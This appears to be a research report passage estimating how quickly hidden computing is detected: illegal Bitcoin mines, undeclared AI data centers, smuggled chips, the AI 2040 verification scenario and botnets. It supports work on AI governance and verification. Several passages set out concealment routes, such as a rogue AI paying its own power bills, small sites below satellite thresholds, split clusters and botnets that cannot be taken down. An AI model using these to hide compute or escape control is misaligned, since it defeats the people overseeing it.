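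A miner who bypasses the meter isn't billed for the power but still draws it from the grid. Suppose a transformer sends 200 kilowatts to a street of shops. The shops' meters record a total of 115 kilowatts, and the wires normally lose another 10. The missing 75 kilowatts would run 25 mining machines. If the gap stays the same after the shops close for the night, a mine is a likely cause.

This is aggregate detection on a small scale. The utility knows that someone on the street is stealing power before it knows who, but it has only a few dozen buildings to check. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that the utility has started using smart meters, which record consumption through the day and make such comparisons much easier.

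Other methods help locate the building. In *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, Weeks, Chan and Ismail describe drones that look for unexpected heat over shops and abandoned houses, and police on the ground who use handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Residents also call in, and some have complained of strange bird noises that turned out to be recordings miners played to cover the sound of their machines.

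Complaints can be quite accurate. In one district, police inspected 75 premises in response to complaints and found illegal mining in 30, according to Digital Money Box's *Malaysia Seizes 1,720 Bitcoin Mining Machines in Electricity Theft Crackdown*. In the northern state of Perlis, the public reported disruptions to the power supply, a side effect of the theft that neighbors could notice without knowing anything about mining. The police raids that followed uncovered 259 machines at seven premises (The Sun Daily's *Police bust illegal bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment* (2026)).

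### How long a Malaysian mine lasts

No official source gives the average life of a mine before a raid, but the utility's losses, about 330,000 ringgit per site, allow a rough estimate. The Vibes' *Bitcoin mining operation busted in Terengganu over illegal power theft* (2025) describes a group whose 45 machines cost the utility 36,000 ringgit a month, or 800 ringgit per machine. At that rate, an average site of 25 machines would cost the utility about 20,000 ringgit a month and take nearly 17 months to reach the average loss.

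Individual cases vary widely. The mines in Johor had been running for only about a month. In Perlis, the estimated loss was 15.55 million ringgit, or 60,000 per machine, which would mean more than six years of theft at the Terengganu rate. Those mines may have been that old, they may once have held many more machines, or the utility may have calculated the losses differently.

If 17 months is about right, the detection rate is at most 0.7 a year. The true rate would be lower if many miners move out before anyone finds them, because a site that closes early leaves less time for a raid and is never counted. Weeks and colleagues report that miners do move between empty shops and deserted houses. Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025) describes the utility's database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises, which could be valuable when miners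 move because a name can connect a new site to an old one.

Another estimate uses the number of machines. Philpot puts Malaysia's hashrate at about 6 EH/s, which would take 30,000 machines as fast as those in Xinjiang or 60,000 running at half the speed. Police seized an average of about 17,000 machines a year, so the seizure rate would be between 0.3 and 0.6 a year. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the location data, and the 6 EH/s includes legal mines, so the rate for illegal mines alone would be higher. Still, the two methods share few assumptions, and both suggest that a typical mine runs for between one and three years.

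Finding an illegal mine doesn't necessarily stop its operator. Police made about one arrest for every five raids, so many operators lost their machines but were free to set up again. Because the machines can be replaced, a raid may be more like a business expense to them than like the destruction of the Al Kibar reactor.

### Iran's uncounted machines

In 2021 Iran had 50 licensed cryptocurrency mining centers drawing a combined 209 megawatts, but 85 percent of the country's mining was unlicensed and therefore illegal, according to Fortune. The government enlisted spies to look for machines in places ranging from homes to mosques. Cheap electricity is the main attraction for miners, and schools and mosques get it at subsidized prices or free, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*.

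By February 2025 Iran's state power company, Tavanir, had confiscated over 240,000 machines that used about 800 megawatts (bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025)). Estimates at the time suggested that three times as many were still running, so the authorities would have found about a quarter. Similarly, a Tavanir official quoted by Iran International said 700,000 illegal machines were still active.

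Other officials gave lower numbers. Late in 2025 the head of Tehran Province's electricity distributor said 427,000 machines were running nationwide, according to WANA, an Iranian news agency. CoinGeek reports that he estimated 95 percent of them were illegal. On those figures, the share found rises to about 37 percent.

Both counts of active machines may be too high. Philpot estimates that Iran's entire hashrate was only about 9 EH/s before American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. If 427,000 machines produced that, each ran at about a tenth of the speed of the machines in Xinjiang while using at least as much power. Old equipment could explain part of the gap, and Iranian miners who connect through foreign servers could explain more of it. Officials also had a motive to exaggerate, because they were blaming illegal miners for blackouts. If the machines ran at a quarter of the Xinjiang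 speed, only 180,000 of them would be needed to produce 9 EH/s, and the share found would be 57 percent.

The range of 25 to 57 percent is therefore very uncertain and probably too high. It compares all the machines the authorities had ever seized with those running at one moment, so it leaves out any that miners used and retired without being caught.

The strikes that damaged Iran's power system reduced mining more than police raids did. The country's hashrate fell to about 2 EH/s after the strikes and stayed there. Even a mine that inspectors haven't found can't run during a blackout without its own generators. Police were still finding mines that summer, including 489 machines in the province of Khuzestan in June 2026 (Monexus (2026)).

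### Mines inside institutions

Some miners use their employer's electricity. In December 2021, a town official in Cohasset, Massachusetts, found 11 computers in a crawl space under the high school. Prosecutors later charged the town's assistant facilities director. They dated the theft of electricity from late April, so detection took under eight months, during which the machines used about $17,500 of power. The school's meter recorded all of it, so the utility had no missing power to investigate. Someone walking through the building noticed that something was out of place.

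Engineers at Russia's nuclear weapons center in Sarov were caught much sooner after giving themselves away. They tried to mine cryptocurrency on a supercomputer that the center kept off the internet for security. Mining required an outside connection, and connecting the computer alerted the security department, according to Russian press reports in February 2018. The reports do not say how long the engineers had been preparing.

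### Stolen power and paid-for power

Electricity theft helps investigators because it creates a gap in the utility's accounts and can overload local equipment. It also gives the utility a financial reason to look, and makes the operation criminal even where mining is legal. The Malaysian detection rates depend on all of these effects, so they cannot be assumed to apply to a mine that pays for its electricity.

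Many illegal mines in Iran pose as factories to get the cheap power meant for industry, and inspectors have found them on factories' subsidized connections and in tunnels, according to ForkLog. These miners may pay for their power, but they lie about what it is for. A steady load day and night can reveal them, but some real factories have one too, so it is weaker evidence than a transformer supplying more power than its customers' meters record.

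In 2026 Russian authorities found that a company set up by a legislator in the Krasnoyarsk region had been illegally mining cryptocurrency at a forest site disguised as an apiary (CNews' *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (2026)).

No good figures exist for mines that pay full price for electricity and give nobody a reason to complain. Where mining is legal, no one is looking for them. In China, the estimated 115 EH/s still running five years after the ban is consistent with a very low detection rate, but also with officials who knew about the mines and left them alone. A rogue AI with money could pay its electricity bills, and most utilities would have no financial reason to investigate it. The Malaysian estimate of 0.3 to 0.7 a year is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for small sites that pay their bills, unless someone began monitoring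 power use specifically to find them.

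## Undeclared AI data centers and diverted chips

No company or government is publicly known to have built a large AI data center in secret and later been exposed by outsiders. We therefore can't calculate a detection lag for AI data centers as we can for Dimona or Fordow, which have a start date and a confirmation date. Perhaps nobody has tried to hide one, since until recently few operators had a reason to, and many advertise their sites to investors. The lack of known cases is also consistent with someone having built one and kept it secret.

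The evidence is indirect. Researchers have mapped data centers whose owners made little effort to conceal them, prosecutors and journalists have tracked smuggled chips, and forecasters have modeled how much computing a government could hide. The smuggling cases are especially useful because they involve deliberate concealment.

### Mapping the visible data centers

Epoch AI looks for candidate sites in public sources and earlier research. It then checks them against building permits, company documents and satellite images, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Cooling equipment best distinguishes a data center from other buildings, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that must be removed. A site's cooling equipment therefore gives a rough estimate of its power, which in turn gives a rough estimate of how many chips it has. Epoch AI has said that the true cooling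 capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on how fast the fans run.

Epoch AI has located about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Outsiders therefore know the owner but not the location of at least 12.7 million chips. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial data centers, since Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites.

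Epoch AI does not attribute another 4.5 million chips to specific companies. It assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit may be too low, because known owners could also hide some of their chips. If they concealed one in twenty of their 12.7 million chips, that would add 635,000.

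### How small a site satellites can find

The 10-megawatt threshold for satellite searches comes from a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software recognized every site above that size and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten, who report the result, do not say how many larger sites were in the sample, so it is hard to know how much evidence the perfect score provides. The four misses are weak evidence too, because software that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so recognition could start to fail anywhere in that range.

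False alarms matter too when analysts search a whole country. If software scanned a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged one in every thousand, analysts would have to check a thousand false leads. But intelligence agencies may have better methods than a researcher working with public images.

Cooling equipment gives a good physical reason to expect a detection threshold near 10 megawatts. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Smaller clusters can use much more common equipment. Chillers of the kind that can cool 1,000 H100-equivalents serve buildings with about a fifth of American commercial floor space, and 43 percent of commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners like those that can cool 100 H100-equivalents.

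Inspectors looking for smaller data centers also have more places to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors who visited a thousand sites a year would need 4 to 16 months to cover those above 10 megawatts, and 10 to 30 years to cover all those above 0.1 megawatts. These visits would cover only buildings already identified as data centers.

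Whether a small site matters depends on what its operator could do before anyone found it. Training an AI model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, *C*. If *N* chips each perform *r* operations per second and the operator keeps them busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the training run takes

time = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*)

Proposed agreements on AI would set very different limits on *C*. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵ and two set it at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent and 30 percent use.

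| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | 9 hours | 4 days | 13 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 4 days | 39 days | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel | 39 days | 13 months | 106 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | 13 months | 11 years | Over 1,000 years |

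Satellites could help considerably in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because breaking it within a year or so takes a site of about 100 megawatts. They would be nearly useless for enforcing the strictest limit, 10²⁴ operations, because a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in less than six weeks and a satellite search would probably miss a site that small. At the illustrative detection rate of 0.3 a year used earlier, outsiders would have about a 3 percent chance of finding the site in that time. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as five Bitcoin mining machines.

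These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment would make detection harder, although Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would still be difficult to hide.

Satellite images show more during construction, but construction can be quick. By its own account, the AI company xAI took 122 days in 2024 to set up a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis. American agencies took about as long to confirm the reactor at Dimona after receiving the oil executive's tip. Fitting out an existing building also avoids most of the digging that drew attention to Natanz and Fordow.

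### Smuggled chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. A Washington research group, the Center for a New American Security, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small in scale but would grow. In 2024, reporters from several newspapers found banned chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 12 alleged smuggling operations from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They range from a college student with six chips to a scheme with about 80,000. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power, so the total depends heavily on whether those allegations are correct.

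The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse them of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. They also say the front company could not store or use so many servers, which anyone comparing its orders with its premises could have noticed.

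The US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. The charges were public by April 2026, within about a year of the shipments that the indictment describes most precisely. Prosecutors say the scheme grew over time, and if it began before those shipments, it took longer to be exposed.

In the second case, the chips seem to be missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centers found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Bloomberg reported the gap of 50,000. Like the difference between the electricity measured at a transformer and at its customers' meters in Malaysia, this gap shows that something is missing but not where it went. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of these chips went to China.

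Smaller cases have stronger proof. According to a plea deal, the company Hao Global shipped 1,776 H100 chips that are believed to have reached China. Their combined computing power is about 1 percent of that in the Supermicro case.

An inspection doesn't always stop a shipment. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI's list includes the order, with 2,400 chips, and leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, so the order apparently went through. Nvidia's staff may have been checking the installation more than who was buying the chips.

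### How much smuggling stays hidden

Epoch AI used two methods to try to account for undetected chip smuggling. The first divides the amount of smuggling in known allegations by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI guessed that this share is about 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, although a note in the same report gives the upper bound as 60 percent. The guess draws on detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud.

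Dividing 282,000 H100-equivalents by 0.25 gives 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median from this method is lower, at 530,000, because Epoch AI discounts the allegations for errors and for chips that may never have reached China.

The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Sellers need to attract buyers, so reporters can find them. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by 204 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then raised the upper end for a period of unusually heavy demand in 2025 and added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. The resulting median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

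Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000. That estimate and Epoch AI's second method both draw on an earlier calculation by CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI's two methods are more independent, since one relies mostly on American indictments and the other on Chinese shops, but both may count some of the same chips.

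The 25 percent figure is the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light so far, however long that took, so it is also not the kind of detection rate calculated for illegal mines. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can uncover years of earlier deals. By then the chips are in use, so an agency could eventually expose nearly every smuggler and still leave most of the chips in place.

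The published accounts of these cases deal mainly with orders, shipments and missing stock, and contain little about the buildings where the chips ended up. At a kilowatt each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill 66 sites of 10 megawatts. These sites may not be very well hidden, since their owners have little to fear from the local authorities. As with China's Bitcoin mines, foreigners can be confident that the machines exist without knowing where they are.

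### Following the chips instead of the buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking chips is more promising than searching for data centers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and dominates the specialized packaging they need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory for these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Inspectors could watch these few places and follow each chip from the factory to the building where it is installed.

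Tracking chips works about as well for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand, whereas a satellite search fails as sites get smaller. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for the chips already sold when tracking began. In the worst case, governments could also halt chip production, but they have no fallback if a search for buildings fails, because nobody knows that it has failed.

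The smuggling cases offer some support for this view, because the front company's orders and Megaspeed's missing stock are both discrepancies that a chip register is meant to reveal. But a sales record identifies only the first buyer, which in the Supermicro case was a front, so a register would need repeated checks that the chips were still where their owners said. Thieves could also take chips in transit, and small thefts matter more if a small cluster is enough to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which are far more widely scattered.

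Chips that have already been diverted should make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock reaches 200 million by 2029, as the AI 2040 scenario assumes, chips made before 2026 will be only about a tenth of the total, and some of them will have worn out. However, this is reassuring only if dangerous projects keep needing more computing power. If better algorithms reduce the amount they need, a hidden stock of old chips could become more dangerous over time.

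### The AI 2040 estimates

The most detailed public estimates of how well a government could hide AI chips come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. The group recommends this plan rather than predicting it, and one of the scenario's supplements covers how China might cheat.

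The supplement assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, while the United States enforces its own policies well. Under these assumptions, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median was about 1.5 million when the scenario was published, but the part of the scenario in which China cheats uses about 500,000.

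Other descriptions of the plan give similar figures. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of the chips are in enormous data centers, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a figure of about 99 percent for the share of AI computing power that is in large data centers governments could declare.

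These figures are far more optimistic than Epoch AI's public tracing, which leaves 22 percent of chips without an identified owner. Part of the reason is that Epoch AI has to work from published information, while inspectors in the scenario have the sales records.

The smuggling estimates are harder to reconcile with the scenario. If Epoch AI's median is right, smugglers had moved 3 percent of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the AI 2040 interval. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the smuggling took at least two years and left a good deal of evidence. But AI 2040's lower figure depends on the United States getting much better at enforcement before an agreement begins.

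The missing Megaspeed chips might not meet the "unambiguous" standard, although they would certainly be grounds for suspicion. An American government might learn that something was wrong long before it could prove a violation to China or anyone else.

### The chance of finding the project later

The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent covers only the diversion of the chips. A secret project would then have to run undetected long enough to achieve something. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team wrote that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the agreement, and put its chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to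 win.

These probabilities combine detection with technical progress, so it is hard to tell how much detection the team expects. If the project needed all 11 years from 2029 to 2040 and was otherwise certain to succeed, a 10 percent chance of staying hidden that long would mean a detection rate of about 0.21 a year and a median time to detection of 3.3 years. If the project might also fail for technical reasons, the detection rate could be lower and still produce the same 10 percent. The estimate is therefore compatible with a secret project running for many years.

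The team thinks it very likely that other countries would detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but is less sure they would without new technology. In the scenario, by 2040 governments have reliable lie detectors and can check what AI systems are doing without seeing private data. Neither technology is ready for this use today, and lie detectors have a long history of falling short of expectations. The prediction that nobody could keep a project secret until 2040 is no more reliable than the prediction that these tools will work.

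### Criticisms of the estimates

Critics have asked what would happen if a secret project discovered a much more efficient kind of AI, perhaps one that works more like a brain, for which a few hundred thousand chips might be plenty. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the model answered that architectural breakthroughs that need little computing power seem to be rare. The defender added that researchers have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that the plan gives no special reason to expect that to change.

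The team also expects ideas to leak into a secret project more easily than chips. Its plan therefore lets legal computing power grow but holds back new algorithms, so that the project falls further behind. This is a fair answer if progress continues roughly as usual. But past breakthroughs came almost entirely from human researchers, and they may be a poor guide once AI systems do much of the research.

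A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a different objection, to the scenario's argument that a covert project would not be worth attempting because it would probably fail. The reader noted that China could benefit from the agreement even if its secret project achieved nothing, since the agreement would slow the United States. If so, a low chance of success might not deter anyone. This doesn't change the chance of detecting a given project, but it is a reason to expect more attempts.

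The opposite argument is that cheating would be rare because both governments would fear what they might build. One proponent of a stricter plan thought it over 70 percent likely that espionage would uncover a secret project anyway. This is an informal guess, like most of the numbers in the debate, but it relies on spies and informants, who provided the decisive evidence on Al Kibar and Biopreparat, rather than on technology that doesn't exist yet.

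### Training spread over many sites

A secret project can spread its chips across ten small buildings, each less conspicuous than a single large one. But detection rates add up across sites, as they do across watchers. If outsiders would find each of *n* sites independently at a rate *h*, they would find at least one at a rate of *nh*. Splitting the project into ten therefore helps hide it only if outsiders would find each small site at less than a tenth of the rate for the large one. Visibility to satellites may well fall that much. Exposure through human sources is less likely to, because additional sites usually involve more people.

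Discovering one of ten sites also disrupts a project less than discovering a single large one, because it removes only a tenth of the chips and the project can continue. Investigators might follow purchase records or staff from that site to the others, much as Epoch AI expects a captured smuggler to reveal earlier shipments. Keeping the sites separate would make this harder, but it would also be more expensive and less convenient for the operator.

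Chips at separate sites still have to exchange the results of their calculations constantly during training, and links between distant buildings are much slower than those inside one. This has given developers a strong reason to build large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten list trends that will make enforcement harder, including more efficient algorithms, faster chips, and training methods that need less communication.

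Alexander expects these trends to limit how long any agreement of this kind can last. In *Introducing Plan A*, he writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, governments will no longer be able to verify an agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks this is at least a decade or two away, depending on how quickly algorithms improve.

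### Whether rivals can watch each other's AI projects

Governments also want to know what their rivals are doing when no agreement gives them the right to inspect. Some deterrence proposals assume that a state could recognize a dangerous foreign AI project in time to sabotage it.

Satellites are well suited to finding undeclared data centers because they don't need the host country's permission. Drones and aircraft provide much sharper images, but a government can close its airspace to them, and utilities' records are available only if the host country cooperates. The states most capable of building a very large secret data center are also the most able to block every method of detection except satellites and spies.

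A government could run a forbidden project inside a known data center instead of building a secret one, much as North Korea installed centrifuges in a building that had made reactor fuel. From above, a cluster serving chatbot users looks the same as one training a new model, so proposed agreements include inspectors and monitoring devices inside declared sites as well as searches for undeclared ones.

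CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, on China's likely strategy, says China will probably gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more to keep up with American laboratories, and buildings of that size are easy to see. The paper also says China has reasons to conceal its weaknesses and strengths so that the United States cannot predict what it will do. Foreign analysts could therefore have a good list of Chinese data centers but know little about what the AI systems in them can do.

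The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can too. A dangerous advance in AI produces no such signal. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and a leader who wanted to attack a rival's data centers for other reasons could use an ambiguous warning as a pretext. In the same discussion, one of AI 2040's authors argued that even a loose arrangement with open research would significantly improve on the present situation.

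The comparison with radar may set too high a standard. American agencies correctly identified Al Kibar without any radar-like signal. But that took about six years, and they only had to determine whether one building contained a reactor. Judging how capable a rival's AI has become is harder, and the answer could change within months.

American intelligence agencies may already have better ways to detect hidden AI computing than the public knows. Even so, the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that they develop and deploy ways to monitor AI computing without relying on other countries' cooperation.

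## Botnets

A secret data center needs chips, a building and a power supply, and each of these leaves records with people outside the project. A botnet operator avoids all three by hijacking machines that other people have bought, housed and plugged in, so satellites and electricity meters are useless for finding a botnet. But the hijacked machines have to receive commands, which leaves traces in network traffic.

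Operators use botnets mainly to make money. They can launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. They can also rent out the hijacked machines as proxies, which relay a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home.

### How defenders find a botnet

A company that carries internet traffic can see which machines contact each other, even if it can't read their messages. Black Lotus Labs, the research group at the network company Lumen, searches Lumen's traffic for unusual clusters. If many routers of one brand start contacting the same unfamiliar server, its analysts investigate. The group says its methods often detect a botnet as soon as a control server comes online, but it can only know this about the botnets it has found.

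Researchers also capture samples of the malicious software, often by leaving vulnerable computers online as bait. A sample usually reveals the addresses the software contacts for instructions. If researchers or police can take over one of those addresses, the infected machines connect to them instead of to the operator. Researchers call this a sinkhole, and it provides the best counts of a botnet's size.

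Even these counts are rough, because a sinkhole records internet addresses and many home connections change address often. The sinkhole for the Conficker botnet logged 223 million addresses in 2009, when the botnet had at most a few million machines (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*).

### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, but many people had not installed the fix. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* dates the worm's first attacks to mid-November. According to DomainTools, the industry group that later fought it says it surfaced on November 21, so detection took a matter of days.

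Conficker was easy to notice because it scanned random internet addresses and soon reached researchers' decoy computers. Porras and colleagues recorded more than 13,000 infections on their decoy network by the end of December, and counted 1.5 million infected addresses in 206 countries.

Stopping it was much harder. Microsoft, antivirus companies and the organizations that manage internet addresses formed a working group in late January 2009. Each day, infected machines checked 250 new web addresses for instructions. Researchers worked out the list and registered or blocked the addresses before the operators could use them. This cut off most of the botnet, but the group made small mistakes on two days in March, and the operators regained part of it. In April they began using those machines to sell fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought.

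The operators eventually abandoned Conficker, but nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014. Asghari and colleagues found that national centers set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

The machines that stayed infected did little harm because nobody could send them orders. Cutting off communications would not stop copies of an AI system that could act on their own, so the slow cleanup is a more worrying precedent now than it was in 2009.

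### 911 S5

A botnet called 911 S5 operated for much longer. US prosecutors allege that YunHe Wang, a Chinese citizen, and others built it from 2014 to July 2022 by hiding malicious software in pirated software and in VPN programs, which people install for privacy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, it included millions of home computers, with more than 19 million internet addresses. Customers paid to route their traffic through these computers and allegedly used the service to steal billions of dollars, including $5.9 billion in unemployment benefits.

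Investigators found 911 S5 by looking into a fraud committed by its customers. Criminals in Ghana and the United States had used the service while placing about 2,525 orders with stolen credit cards at an online store for the US military, and investigators traced the IP addresses back to the service.

The Justice Department does not say when this happened. The journalist Brian Krebs profiled 911 S5 in July 2022, and the service shut down later that month. Police arrested Wang in May 2024 and seized more than 70 servers, some of which belonged to a successor service.

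Public exposure of 911 S5 took up to eight years. Suspicion could arise much sooner, because the service had to advertise to customers, although it kept secret how it had obtained its IP addresses.

### Raptor Train

Raptor Train was a botnet of home and office routers, cameras and storage devices. Black Lotus Labs dates its formation to May 2020, although someone registered one of its web addresses in September 2019. In *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*, the U.S. Department of Justice attributes the botnet to hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, and says Black Lotus Labs first identified it in July 2023.

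For most of the three years before that, the botnet was small. Analysts later traced one to five control servers for the years 2020 to 2022. In the early summer of 2023 it grew from about 10,000 active devices to over 60,000, and Black Lotus Labs discovered it around the same time, while investigating hijacked routers. The growth may have led to the discovery, though the timing could be a coincidence.

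The FBI took control of the botnet's servers in September 2024, 14 months after the discovery. In the meantime, the operators had expanded from 11 control servers to about 60. More than 200,000 devices had belonged to the botnet at some point, and the operators had used it to scan American military and government networks. They also unsuccessfully attacked the FBI's equipment during the takedown.

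A hijacked device stayed in the Raptor Train botnet for about 17 days on average. The malware ran in memory and usually disappeared when the device restarted. With 30,000 devices active in August 2024, the operators had to hijack about 1,800 a day to keep the botnet the same size. They could do so because so many devices on the internet are poorly protected.

### Kimwolf

The Kimwolf botnet mostly hijacked cheap Android TV boxes. It grew out of Aisuru, a botnet active since August 2024. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the operators moved to TV boxes around August 2025.

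The Hacker News (2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs noticed suspicious connections from Canadian addresses that September. On October 24, a partner gave a sample of the software to XLab, a Chinese security laboratory. The web address that Kimwolf's machines contacted for orders was already second in the internet company Cloudflare's ranking of the world's most popular addresses, and it passed Google a week later.

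XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that the laboratory took over one of the Kimwolf botnet's control addresses at the start of December. XLab counted 1.83 million internet addresses on December 4, probably because someone else had disabled other control servers and the infected machines were trying to connect to a substitute. The laboratory concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. Prosecutors later gave a more cautious figure of over one million, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*.

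On March 19, 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two rival botnets, which together had over three million devices (U.S. Department of Justice, *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, 2026). In May, Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old Ottawa man. The news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had named him in February after tracing his email addresses, registrations on criminal forums, and posts on Telegram and Discord.

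CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported in August 2026 that a new version of Kimwolf was running after the arrest. It finds its control servers through a public blockchain, so police can't order any company to remove the record. Researchers don't know whether the same people run it.

### Lag and response in the four cases

| | Conficker | 911 S5 | Raptor Train | Kimwolf |
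|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-November 2008 | 2014 | May 2020 | About August 2025 |
| Discovery | By November 21, 2008 | Public by July 2022, perhaps known earlier | July 2023 | September 2025 (traffic), October 2025 (sample) |
| Detection lag | Days | Up to 8 years | About 3 years | 1 to 3 months |
| Loss of control servers | From February 2009 | May 2024 | September 2024 | March 2026 |
| Time from discovery to that loss | About 3 months | At least 22 months | 14 months | 5 to 6 months |
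| Size | Up to 4 million active addresses | 19 million addresses over its life | 60,000 devices at its peak | 1 to 2 million devices |

A botnet's size is a poor guide to how easily it can be found, although large nuclear plants were generally easier to find than small ones. 911 S5, with millions of computers, may have gone undiscovered for longer than the much smaller Raptor Train. Conficker drew attention by attacking computers at random, and Kimwolf by sending so many requests to one address that the address appeared in a public ranking. 911 S5 and Raptor Train, by contrast, mostly relayed traffic that looked ordinary.

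Proxy botnets of this kind are now common. In July 2026, Black Lotus Labs was tracking more than 30 of them, with nearly 20 million addresses active on a typical day. Google disrupted one of the largest, IPIDEA, in January 2026. It was working again within hours, though with about a quarter fewer machines, and by early July it was larger than before the disruption.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

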